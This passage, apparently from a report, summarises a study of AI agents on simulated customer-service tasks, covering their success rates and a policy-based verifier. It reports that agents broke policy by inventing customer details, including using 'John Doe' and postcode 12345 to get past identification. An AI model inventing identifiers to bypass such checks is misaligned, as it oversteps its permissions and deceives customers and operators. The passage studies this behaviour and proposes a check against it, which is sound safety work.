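Sah and colleagues also report success rates of only about 6% to 26% after an intervention, but the rejections themselves may have lowered success only slightly, because these agents rarely succeeded anyway. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs that had no rejections or tool errors and in 18.7% of runs that had only rejections. The success rate fell to 7.7% in runs that had both.

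The extra computation improved safety only slightly in this experiment. With the policy-based verifier, the share of runs that completed the task without breaking the policy rose by at most four percentage points. In one common violation, the agent invented a customer's details or an order number. When one customer hesitated to share identifying information, the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed check that every identifier in a tool call has already appeared in the session's records, which would catch such inventions without another model call.
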